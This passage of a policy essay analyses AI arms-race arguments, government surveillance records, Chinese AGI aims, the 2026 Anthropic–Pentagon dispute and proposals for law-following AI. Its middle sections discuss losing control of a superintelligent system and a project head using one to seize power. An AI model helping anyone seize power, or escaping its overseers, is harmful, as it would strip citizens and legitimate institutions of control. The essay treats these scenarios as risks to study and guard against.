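| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Operators had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck welfare checks | Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged more applicants who were not Dutch | City dismantled it |
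| Lavender military targeting | Israel and Gaza | Analysts reportedly checked some targets for only 20 seconds | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Directed police towards an ethnic minority | Expanding |
| Sfera facial recognition | Moscow metro | Helped police detain 141 people over protests by 2022 | Expanding |

Several features recurred in the democracies. Officials combined databases that different bodies had collected for different purposes. Rules had gaps, as in Britain, where police relied on a patchwork of recommendations instead of a law on facial recognition. Formal human checks were easy to bypass. Flock's American network had a further weakness because its ownership was so scattered. Businesses and homeowners' associations own the footage from their cameras and face looser rules than the police, so informal sharing can help federal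 agencies get around state laws. Nobody is responsible for the whole network, which makes it hard to shut down.

Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type does not fully explain where these features appear. That conclusion is fair but limited. They studied six systems, chosen partly because the public knows a lot about them, so their comparison cannot show how common the problems are. They also leave the features that might protect people to later research, and they treat systems of very different scale and purpose alike. A vague entry in an American police log and mass detention in Xinjiang can both count as failures of oversight, although the detention has done far more harm.

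The last column contains some evidence in the democracies' favor. Amsterdam's system was the only one that officials formally dismantled, and they did so after bias audits that the city had let outsiders help with. Lavender is more comparable to air control in Iraq. The people it was used to target could not vote in Israeli elections, and lawyers disagree about whether Gaza was under Israeli rule at the time. Israel's army says that analysts verify each target under international law, but press investigations dispute this.

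### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman apply these worries to a future American project to build superintelligence. They adopt two assumptions from those who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand the stakes and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, a race would be self-defeating.

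A state that wanted to win would face three dangers. First, its rivals might attack before it finished. Second, it might lose control of the system. Rivals could keep pace with slow progress, so only a very sudden jump in capability would give one state a decisive military lead, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. Third, even if the state avoided both dangers, a company, a project leader or part of the security services would hold an unmatched weapon, which could be used at home because an advantage large enough to defeat China would also be large enough to defeat the rest of the American government.

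Racing makes this last danger harder to manage because the project would have to move fast and in secret. Katzke and Futerman think the AI would need to follow constitutional principles even against its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing such an AI would require work in law and political philosophy as well as engineering, and a rushed project would leave little time for any of it. Katzke and Futerman suspect that no effective limits on such a system are possible, in which case the best result would be an enlightened despotism.

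They model the choice between the United States and China as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example both states get a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

$$10p > 2p + (1 - p),$$

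which is true whenever $p$ is above one in nine. The figures are only illustrative, and the result depends on the lone racer getting so little. Someone who thought that winning alone was worth 12 would always race, whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

A more basic weakness of the model is that it treats each state as a single player. Concentrated power at home is a loss for American citizens and most of Congress, but it may be a gain for the president or executive who would hold it. If those people decide whether to race, the third danger might encourage them to do so. This possibility makes the paper's warning about democracy more serious and weakens its grounds for hoping that rational states will cooperate.

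Some people argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, whichever country built it. Suppose an American defence agency builds it first and the head of the project decides to seize power. The AI could defeat the troops the president sent, and the agency could ignore an order from Congress to give up the system. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

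Supporters of this view see two ways to avoid the danger. First, AI progress might be slow, with many groups holding AI at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the last one. That would require companies and governments to share systems they have strong reasons to keep to themselves, and sharing would also help people who want to misuse them. Second, the AI might protect democracy and refuse anyone's orders to overthrow it. This would work only if its makers could not change its values later, so they could not correct a mistake in what they had taught it. They might also permanently prevent people from replacing today's version of democracy with something better.

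This argument holds if one system can defeat every other force in the country and one person can direct it. Both conditions go well beyond the evidence. At least at first, a project head would also depend on staff with access to the system, on power supplies, and on chips in buildings that other people guard. The conclusion is more plausible as the eventual outcome if nobody builds safeguards in time than as a prediction about the first year.

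### Would American dominance be benign?

Advocates of a race seldom defend the claim that it would be good for the United States to win one. Mateusz separates this claim from three others that usually come bundled with it:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to be the first to gain one. He calls this the *beneficial US hegemony thesis*.
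- The United States could gain one soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying is its best option even after other countries react.

Someone could accept any of the first three claims and reject the last. The second claim also doesn't specify whom American dominance would be good for. According to Mateusz, advocates pressed on this usually answer that it would be good for American, Western or democratic values, or for people in general. These answers differ. The bombing of Iraq, for example, served British taxpayers quite well, but that doesn't make it good for people in general.

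Katzke and Futerman accept that a world dominated by the United States would be preferable to one dominated by China or Russia, provided the United States keeps its democratic character. Rendall and colleagues likewise call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States. The premise that American dominance is preferable is therefore strongest when applied to the United States as it has been, but the advocates need it to remain true after the United States has won.

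Mateusz sees another problem with a lead that falls short of world domination. The United States might have to sabotage or attack China to stop it from catching up, and he thinks the American record suggests it would be unwilling to, in which case the lead would achieve little. If it did so, it would be committing what he calls the greatest act of aggression in its history, and other countries would have less reason to think its dominance benign. A lead might still deter attacks or improve America's position in negotiations without any aggression, but these benefits are much smaller than what would justify a race.

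### What flawed checks are worth

People can prefer a democratic holder without claiming that democracies are safe, as long as they think courts, elections and a free press stop some abuses that would otherwise succeed. Suppose that the people in command have a 30 per cent chance of attempting catastrophic misuse in either kind of state, and that nothing would stop them in a dictatorship. If democratic checks stop two attempts in three, the risk from a democratic holder is 10 per cent. If the technology weakens the checks so that they stop only one in three, the risk rises to 20 per cent, which is still below the dictatorship's 30 per cent.

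This reply is sound within limits, and most of the history above is compatible with it. It fails only if the technology disables the checks completely, as the superintelligence argument assumes, or if the checks never covered the victims, as in Iraq. It may also overstate how much half-working institutions help, since Davenport and Armstrong found that democracy hardly reduced repression until a country was already quite democratic.

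Whether a check on a leader works depends on who obeys it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, claiming that national defence required it. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no such power, and he gave the mills back at once. The Court had no troops to enforce its ruling, which worked because Truman accepted it. If he had refused, the officials running the mills for him would have had to choose between obeying him and obeying the Court.

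## How far a government's record predicts what it would do with a decisive advantage

No state has ever held a decisive military technology by the standard used here, so estimates of how a holder would behave have to rely on other evidence, often the government's treatment of its own people. Many people assume that a ruler who gasses villagers or locks up a minority will treat foreigners no better. American leaders used this reasoning to argue for war with Iraq in 2002 and 2003, and that debate is still a good place to examine the assumption.

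### The gassed villages and the case for war

On 7 October 2002, in his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, President George W. Bush said that Saddam Hussein had ordered chemical attacks on Iran and on more than forty Iraqi villages. He said the attacks had killed or injured at least 20,000 people, more than six times the number who died on 11 September 2001. Bush cited them as evidence of a threat to the United States and said that Americans had "every reason to assume the worst". The next day, the White House's *Global Message* (2002), a set of talking points, listed the gassing under the heading "A Unique Threat". In his State of the Union address the following January (White House, 2003), Bush said that trusting in Saddam's sanity and restraint was "not a strategy".

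Bush was right that Iraq had gassed its own villagers, as the evidence from Halabja and Birjinni shows, but what this implied for Americans was doubtful. On the day of the Cincinnati speech, the CIA (2002) sent Senator Bob Graham a letter that declassified part of a closed hearing. A senior intelligence witness had told senators that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future if he did not feel threatened. If the United States attacked first, the witness said, the likelihood that he would use chemical or biological weapons was "pretty high". The CIA added in the letter that Saddam would become more likely to use such weapons, for blackmail or otherwise, as his arsenal grew. It had left its judgments about Saddam's decisions out of its recent public paper on Iraq's weapons.

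John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, two political scientists who opposed the war, accepted that Saddam had used gas but wrote in *Keeping Saddam in a Box* (The New York Times, February 2003) that this "tells us nothing" about what he might do to America or its allies. In *Can Saddam Be Contained?* (2002), they argued that none of his victims could respond in kind, whereas the United States could. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired conventional missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia but used no chemical weapons, even while the American-led coalition was destroying its army. Senior Iraqis, including the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later said that veiled American threats of nuclear retaliation had deterred them.

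Bush had said that Iraq could avoid retaliation by secretly giving a weapon to terrorists. Mearsheimer and Walt answered that Saddam could never be sure of hiding the handover, and that the United States might destroy him on suspicion alone. That would probably have deterred him, but a ruler willing to gas civilians still seems somewhat more likely to take such a risk than one who is not.

Iraq used no chemical weapons against the American forces that invaded in March 2003, but this did not settle the argument, because it had no usable stockpile. Inspectors concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991.

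### When nobody can retaliate

Mearsheimer and Walt's reply depends on the fear of retaliation, which a decisive military technology would remove. They wrote that nuclear blackmail is feasible only if the blackmailer has nuclear weapons and neither the target nor its allies do. This was reassuring in 2002, when the United States had thousands of warheads. But the holder of a decisive technology would have an advantage like the blackmailer's over every other country. If Saddam had held such a technology, his treatment of the Kurds, who could not retaliate, would have been a better guide to his behaviour than his caution towards the Americans in 1991.

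Mearsheimer and Walt also argue that Saddam was calculating when he invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. In both cases, they say, Iraq was vulnerable and the target looked weak and isolated. Every target looks weak to a state with a decisive advantage. A calculating ruler might therefore change his behaviour more than a reckless one once deterrence disappeared, because deterrence had restrained him more.

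Saddam's gassing of the Kurds does not show that he would have gassed foreigners whenever he could. Kurdish guerrillas were fighting his government, some of them with Iranian help, and he wanted to empty the countryside that sheltered them. He would have had less reason to kill a foreign population that had already given in. With a decisive weapon, he might have relied on threats to obtain oil, territory and obedience, which would still have been a disaster for his neighbours.

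For predicting how Saddam Hussein would have treated foreigners, his use of gas against Iran is more direct evidence than his gassing of Kurds at Halabja. Many governments accused of terrible repression at home have no comparable record abroad, so forecasts of how they would treat foreigners rely much more on how they treat their own people.

### How much the record should change an estimate

*Bayes' theorem*, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the inference requires. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state would be dangerous abroad, meaning that it would use a decisive advantage to kill or subjugate people in other countries. The analyst then learns that the state has used a terrible weapon on its own people. Let $p$ be the first estimate and $r$ the *likelihood ratio*,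 which is how many times likelier such a record is if the state is dangerous abroad than if it is not. The new estimate is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1 - p)}.$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 are dangerous abroad and 80 are not. If 60 per cent of the dangerous states and 20 per cent of the others have a record of a particular crime at home, the record is three times as common among the dangerous states. Twelve dangerous states and 16 others then have the record, so a state with it has a 43 per cent chance (12 in 28) of being dangerous. If 50 per cent of the others have the record instead of 20 per cent, it is only 1.2 times as common among the dangerous states, and the chance falls to 23 per cent (12 in 52). The crime is just as bad in the second case, but it is weaker evidence of danger abroad because more of the states that would leave foreigners alone have also committed it.

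| First estimate | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 23% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 91% |

Mearsheimer and Walt's claim that the gassing "tells us nothing" amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would require a ratio of 76.

The ratio depends first on how many other governments have a similar record. Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh from August 2017 but did not invade its neighbours. Indonesia's army and its allies killed hundreds of thousands of alleged communists in 1965 and 1966, and the same regime invaded East Timor in 1975. A good estimate would need a full list of such governments, including those that never made foreign headlines. Even a full list would be an imperfect guide, because nearly all of these governments had reason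 to fear foreign retaliation.

How well a government's record predicts its behavior also depends on its motive. A government that represses a province because it fears secession has a reason that does not apply to distant countries, but one that kills people because it considers their ethnic group inferior may see many foreigners the same way, as the Nazis did. The ratio should also be higher if the ruler acted without serious provocation, or if no insiders could have stopped him, since personalist leaders start more conflicts.

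Analysts can easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who applied a likelihood ratio of 1.2 separately to each of forty gassed villages would raise the estimate from 20 per cent to 99.7 per cent. But those attacks belonged to one campaign, so after the first few, each additional attack adds little evidence about what the government would do abroad. An analyst makes the same mistake by starting with a high estimate because a state is a dictatorship, then raising it again because the state represses people, as dictatorships usually do.

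### Separating the parts of a forecast

After the intelligence failure over Iraq, American agencies adopted common rules for written analysis. The current version is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The directive distinguishes *likelihood*, the chance that something will happen, from *confidence*, which reflects the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Senior officials had found this combination confusing, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University.

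*Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a secret intelligence estimate from October 2002, reported that the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They were wrong. They had low confidence in their ability to assess when Saddam would use such weapons. A reader who noticed only the judgment about possession could mistakenly think the agencies were sure of an attack.

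The directive also assigns words to ranges of probability: "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent, and "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 per cent. Both results in the Bayesian example, 23 and 43 per cent, count as "unlikely", although one is almost twice the other and either would be alarming if the outcome were foreign domination. It is better to give the number with the word. Confidence in both figures would be low, because the first estimate and the ratio are guesses.

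Capability and intention also need separate evidence. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but did not think the evidence showed a comprehensive programme to build them. Other agencies thought that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium, but the bureau thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now requires analysts to consider alternative explanations such as the rockets, state the assumptions behind a judgment, and identify developments that would change it.

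A forecast also has to allow for a change of government before the technology arrives. Suppose the chance of dangerous behaviour is 40 per cent under the present leadership and 10 per cent under its likely successors, and that each is equally likely to be in power by then. The overall chance is 25 per cent. A forecast based only on the present leadership would therefore be too high, though it would be too low if the successors were likely to be worse.

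### Applying the checks to China and the United States

People often claim that China's treatment of the Uyghurs shows how it would treat the world. Another common claim is that the United States did not abuse its nuclear monopoly, so others can trust it with a decisive lead in AI.

| Check | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What does the record show? | Mass detention in Xinjiang | Two atomic bombings in 1945, then no nuclear attack on the Soviet Union |
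| Could the other side retaliate? | The detainees could not | Japan could not do so in kind; the Soviet Union could have overrun much of Western Europe |
| Is there public evidence of a decisive AI capability? | No | No |
| Who might be in power when it arrives? | Xi, or a successor who may have to share power | A different president after January 2029 |

The evidence of mass detention in Xinjiang is strong, but it supports some forecasts better than others. The Chinese government says its policies there protect the country from separatism and extremism. It also regards Taiwan as part of China, so its conduct in Xinjiang and Hong Kong is fairly relevant to how it might treat the Taiwanese after a conquest. That conduct is much weaker evidence of how it would treat Brazil or Kenya, where it has no territorial claim, and the ratio for those countries might be nearer 1.2 than 3. China could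 still use a decisive advantage to demand obedience from them without wanting to govern them.

American restraint after 1945 has the same weakness as evidence as Saddam's restraint in 1991, because either government could have suffered serious harm if it had attacked. The United States did use atomic bombs on Japan, though in a war that Japan had started. A government's conduct towards weaker countries today may be more informative. In January 2025 Donald Trump declined to rule out using force to obtain Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. A year later he said he would not use force. Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, but they make it harder to assume that American restraint is permanent.

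Official language is also ambiguous. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. American officials would probably quote a Chinese plan that began that way as proof of hostile intentions. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the American plan seeks dominance through wide adoption of American technology, which is more a commercial aim than a military one, but a Chinese official who fears the worst cannot be sure of that.

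### A disputed claim about China's aims

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI (*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the project would get the Pentagon's top priority rating for supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said publicly that China was racing towards AGI.

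The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the report cited no evidence of this. Mateusz, who recounts the criticism, adds that an American project could start the race it was meant to answer. In its key findings, the commission did give evidence of broader Chinese ambitions, including China's aim to lead the world in science and technology and its work on AI for unmanned vehicles, military decisions and "cognitive warfare". But a government can want better drones and a larger AI industry without seeking AGI, let alone seeking to dominate the world with it.

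Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, defended the recommendation in an interview with Axios (2025). He said that everyone seemed to be headed toward AGI, so the United States had to get there first. This argument doesn't depend on China having such a project, because it appeals to the value of being first. Lovely's objection is therefore stronger against Helberg's claim than against the recommendation. But the urgency and the dangers of haste are much harder to justify if China isn't racing.

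More evidence about Chinese aims has appeared since. China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is a detailed national strategy for spreading AI through industry and services, and Transformer reports that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, says that China will explore ways to develop general AI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. But a commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the same Chinese term has appeared in official AI plans since 2017 and may be better translated as "general-purpose AI". The phrase takes up less than half a sentence of the plan's roughly 140 pages.

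Observers disagree about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds it "remarkably subdued" on AI, while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses its promise of "extraordinary measures" to support advanced technology. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expected the plan to build AI into the whole economy and system of government. These readings are compatible if Beijing is ambitious about using AI but cautious about AGI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds no sharp break from the previous two years' policies.

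A government's spending and use of computing power are better evidence of its aims than its published plans, because a government that was secretly racing might also publish a cautious plan. Transformer reports that China has made no concerted move to centralise its computing power, which a serious state project would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has raised about 2 billion dollars, whereas Microsoft alone has invested 13 billion in OpenAI. But China's shortage of advanced chips makes a bet on ever larger models less attractive, so its present behaviour shows only what it has chosen to do under that shortage. Beijing's aims might change if the shortage ended.

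By November 2026, Chinese discussion had moved closer to American concerns. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Some readers took this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories were also openly discussing self-improving AI, and Zhipu wanted its next model to train itself fully. jacquesthibs judges that Chinese companies had begun to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

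Xi's public statements favour cooperation. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that on 19 November he asked the United States to work with China to keep AI under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as saying in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". One would also expect such statements from the leader of a country that is behind and wants access to its rival's technology. Meanwhile, an analyst at the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

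The public evidence shows that China wants to be a leading AI power, that its army wants to use AI, and that some of its companies want to build AGI, but it does not show a state project to gain a decisive advantage. The claim that China was racing for AGI was poorly supported in 2024. In 2026 it is less far-fetched but still unproven. The planned US-China talks could produce better evidence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments expect to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

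### Who gains from the claim

In 2017, seven years before the commission's recommendation, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Transformer describes the episode in its history of how technology companies have used the idea of a race.

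Defence contractors and the Pentagon have also gained from warnings about China. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir, a data company whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Helberg was an adviser to that chief executive while serving on the commission. The Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This does not prove that the warnings caused the spending, since the army may have bought the products because it found them useful.

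Companies cite the AI race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Because the race can be used to justify all three positions, it gives a legislator little help in choosing between them.

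The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Its article also draws on a forthcoming paper that the article's author co-wrote. Beijing benefits if Americans believe it has no plans to race, and Chinese companies benefit if Washington relaxes its controls.

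If a company would warn of a Chinese AGI project whether or not one existed, its warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the chance that the project exists. Documents, spending records or satellite images that the company produced to support the warning might still change it. Statements that are inconvenient for the speaker usually deserve more weight. The CIA's letter of October 2002 undercut the president's case for war on the day he made it, which is a good reason to think the agency believed what it told the senators about Saddam's intentions.

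## What could stop a government from turning military AI on its own people

Nobody can predict with much confidence how a government would use a decisive military technology, so it matters whether anything could restrain the people in command regardless of their intentions. Most restraints work because the people in command need something that others can withhold, such as obedience, money or spare parts. Once they have a decisive advantage, a restraint works only if they still need what others can withhold. A restraint that would stop working at that point may still be worth having, because it can affect what the government builds before then.

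### A supplier that refused

In 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent two military uses of Claude, and the American government punished the company. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

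In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a "supply-chain risk" and cut it off from military work, or he might compel it to supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

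Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California suit | Washington suit |
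|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling, 2026 | 26 March: judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling, 2026 | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by seeking to make a public example of it for criticising them. They had also given it no chance to respond beforehand. There was strong evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security, and afterwards his department kept negotiating for it. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the model was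 running on military systems.

The Washington court was more deferential from the start. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes its April order, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military AI during a war. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the September ruling, which applied a statute covering anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract rather than Anthropic's public statements, since it had never retaliated during years of such statements.

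Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate" all describe hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked.

The dispute was still open in late November. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other suit, the government had appealed against the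 March injunction, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz). Meanwhile, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that a supplier that chooses which lawful missions to support gains a say in military policy that nobody gave it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a military budget, but neither can replace the head of a private company. Officers also need to know that their software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that the August judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The Pentagon's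 spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. On this view, the department had no plans to do what Anthropic feared, but objected to letting the company decide which lawful uses to allow.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It also told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A customer can buy elsewhere when a company declines to sell it something, so declining does not give the company control over the customer.

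These positions conflict less than they seem to. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract. The punishment is the weakest part of the government's case, because a ban on all business with defence contractors, even business unrelated to the military, goes far beyond finding another supplier. Anthropic's case would be weaker if the company alone could provide some vital capability, because its refusal would then come close to a veto over policy.

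Officials have also described the restrictions more broadly than the court did. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order lists only two remaining exclusions among the undisputed facts. Any defence ministry would find a ban on weapons development much harder to accept than those two.

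Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to watch Americans or to run autonomous weapons. Lin wrote in March that such questions were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". Huddleston (2026), in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case*, agrees and says Congress should answer them.

### What "all lawful uses" could include

American law leaves wide gaps around surveillance. The Fourth Amendment normally requires police to get a warrant to search a home or read private letters. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have little protection for records they hand to a business, such as their bank. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires police to get a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company.

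Agencies can often buy similar information without a warrant. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell this data. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought. It said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the locations of phones in the United States. That is far from mass surveillance, but the agency's reading of the law would have allowed many more searches.

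The police usually need no warrant to film a street, because anyone may stand and watch it. One recording of a woman entering a clinic shows little about her, but software that recognised her in every recording from a year could show who her friends are, where she worships and which meetings she attends. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme whose aircraft photographed about 90 per cent of the city for up to twelve hours a day, partly because the images let officers reconstruct people's movements. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning covers networks of ordinary cameras.

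A shortage of staff used to limit what governments could do within these gaps. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, gives the example of a linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. An intelligence agency would save such a person for its most important targets, but an AI system could translate everything at once. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of 16 million. At the same ratio, the United States would need almost two million people, but AI could do much of their reading and listening. *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, points out that a government could use bulk data to list gun owners without passing a law to register them.

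Congress could close some of these gaps. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 that would have required a court order for much of the data that agencies now buy, but the Senate never voted on it. Huddleston also wants rules that stop one agency from reusing data that another collected for a different purpose. A ruler with a decisive advantage could ignore these laws, but he could not obtain ten years of location records that nobody had kept. A law that prevents companies from storing data therefore limits later governments too, at least until they have collected their own.

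No American statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress has gone furthest on nuclear weapons, and Huddleston notes that the 2025 defence authorisation act contains language to preserve human control over launch decisions.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military networks within hours of Trump's order. Its published terms let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful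 use" standard for classified work. In April, press reports described a Google contract that discouraged the two uses Anthropic had excluded but gave Google no veto.

OpenAI's surveillance clause covers the gap that worried Anthropic, on paper. But the word "intentional" leaves room for argument, and the weapons clause allows whatever the department's own policy allows. More fundamentally, a supplier has little way to check whether the government complies. According to Lin's order, Anthropic's limits on its government model were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly what the department did with Claude.

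One company's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of advanced AI for long. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, MeriTalk reports. The switch took effort, and the armed forces still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC.

Competition between AI companies makes their refusals less likely to stop a government. Suppose four companies have equally good models and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing some abuse. The chance that all four refuse is $0.7^4$, or 24 per cent, and the government needs only one to agree. If a single company were far ahead, its refusal would be a much greater obstacle. But the government would then have a stronger reason to compel it, as Hegseth threatened to do, and the company's executives would hold the dangerous advantage themselves. The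 September ruling also gives other suppliers a reason to keep quiet. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Designers could build AI to refuse illegal orders, so that refusal would not depend on a company's courage in each new dispute. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their users loyally, but only within the law. Earlier scholars had imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and his colleagues think AI can now read laws as people do, so designers could train it to comply with the core of constitutional and criminal law as written. The article also proposes placing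 legal duties on the AI itself.

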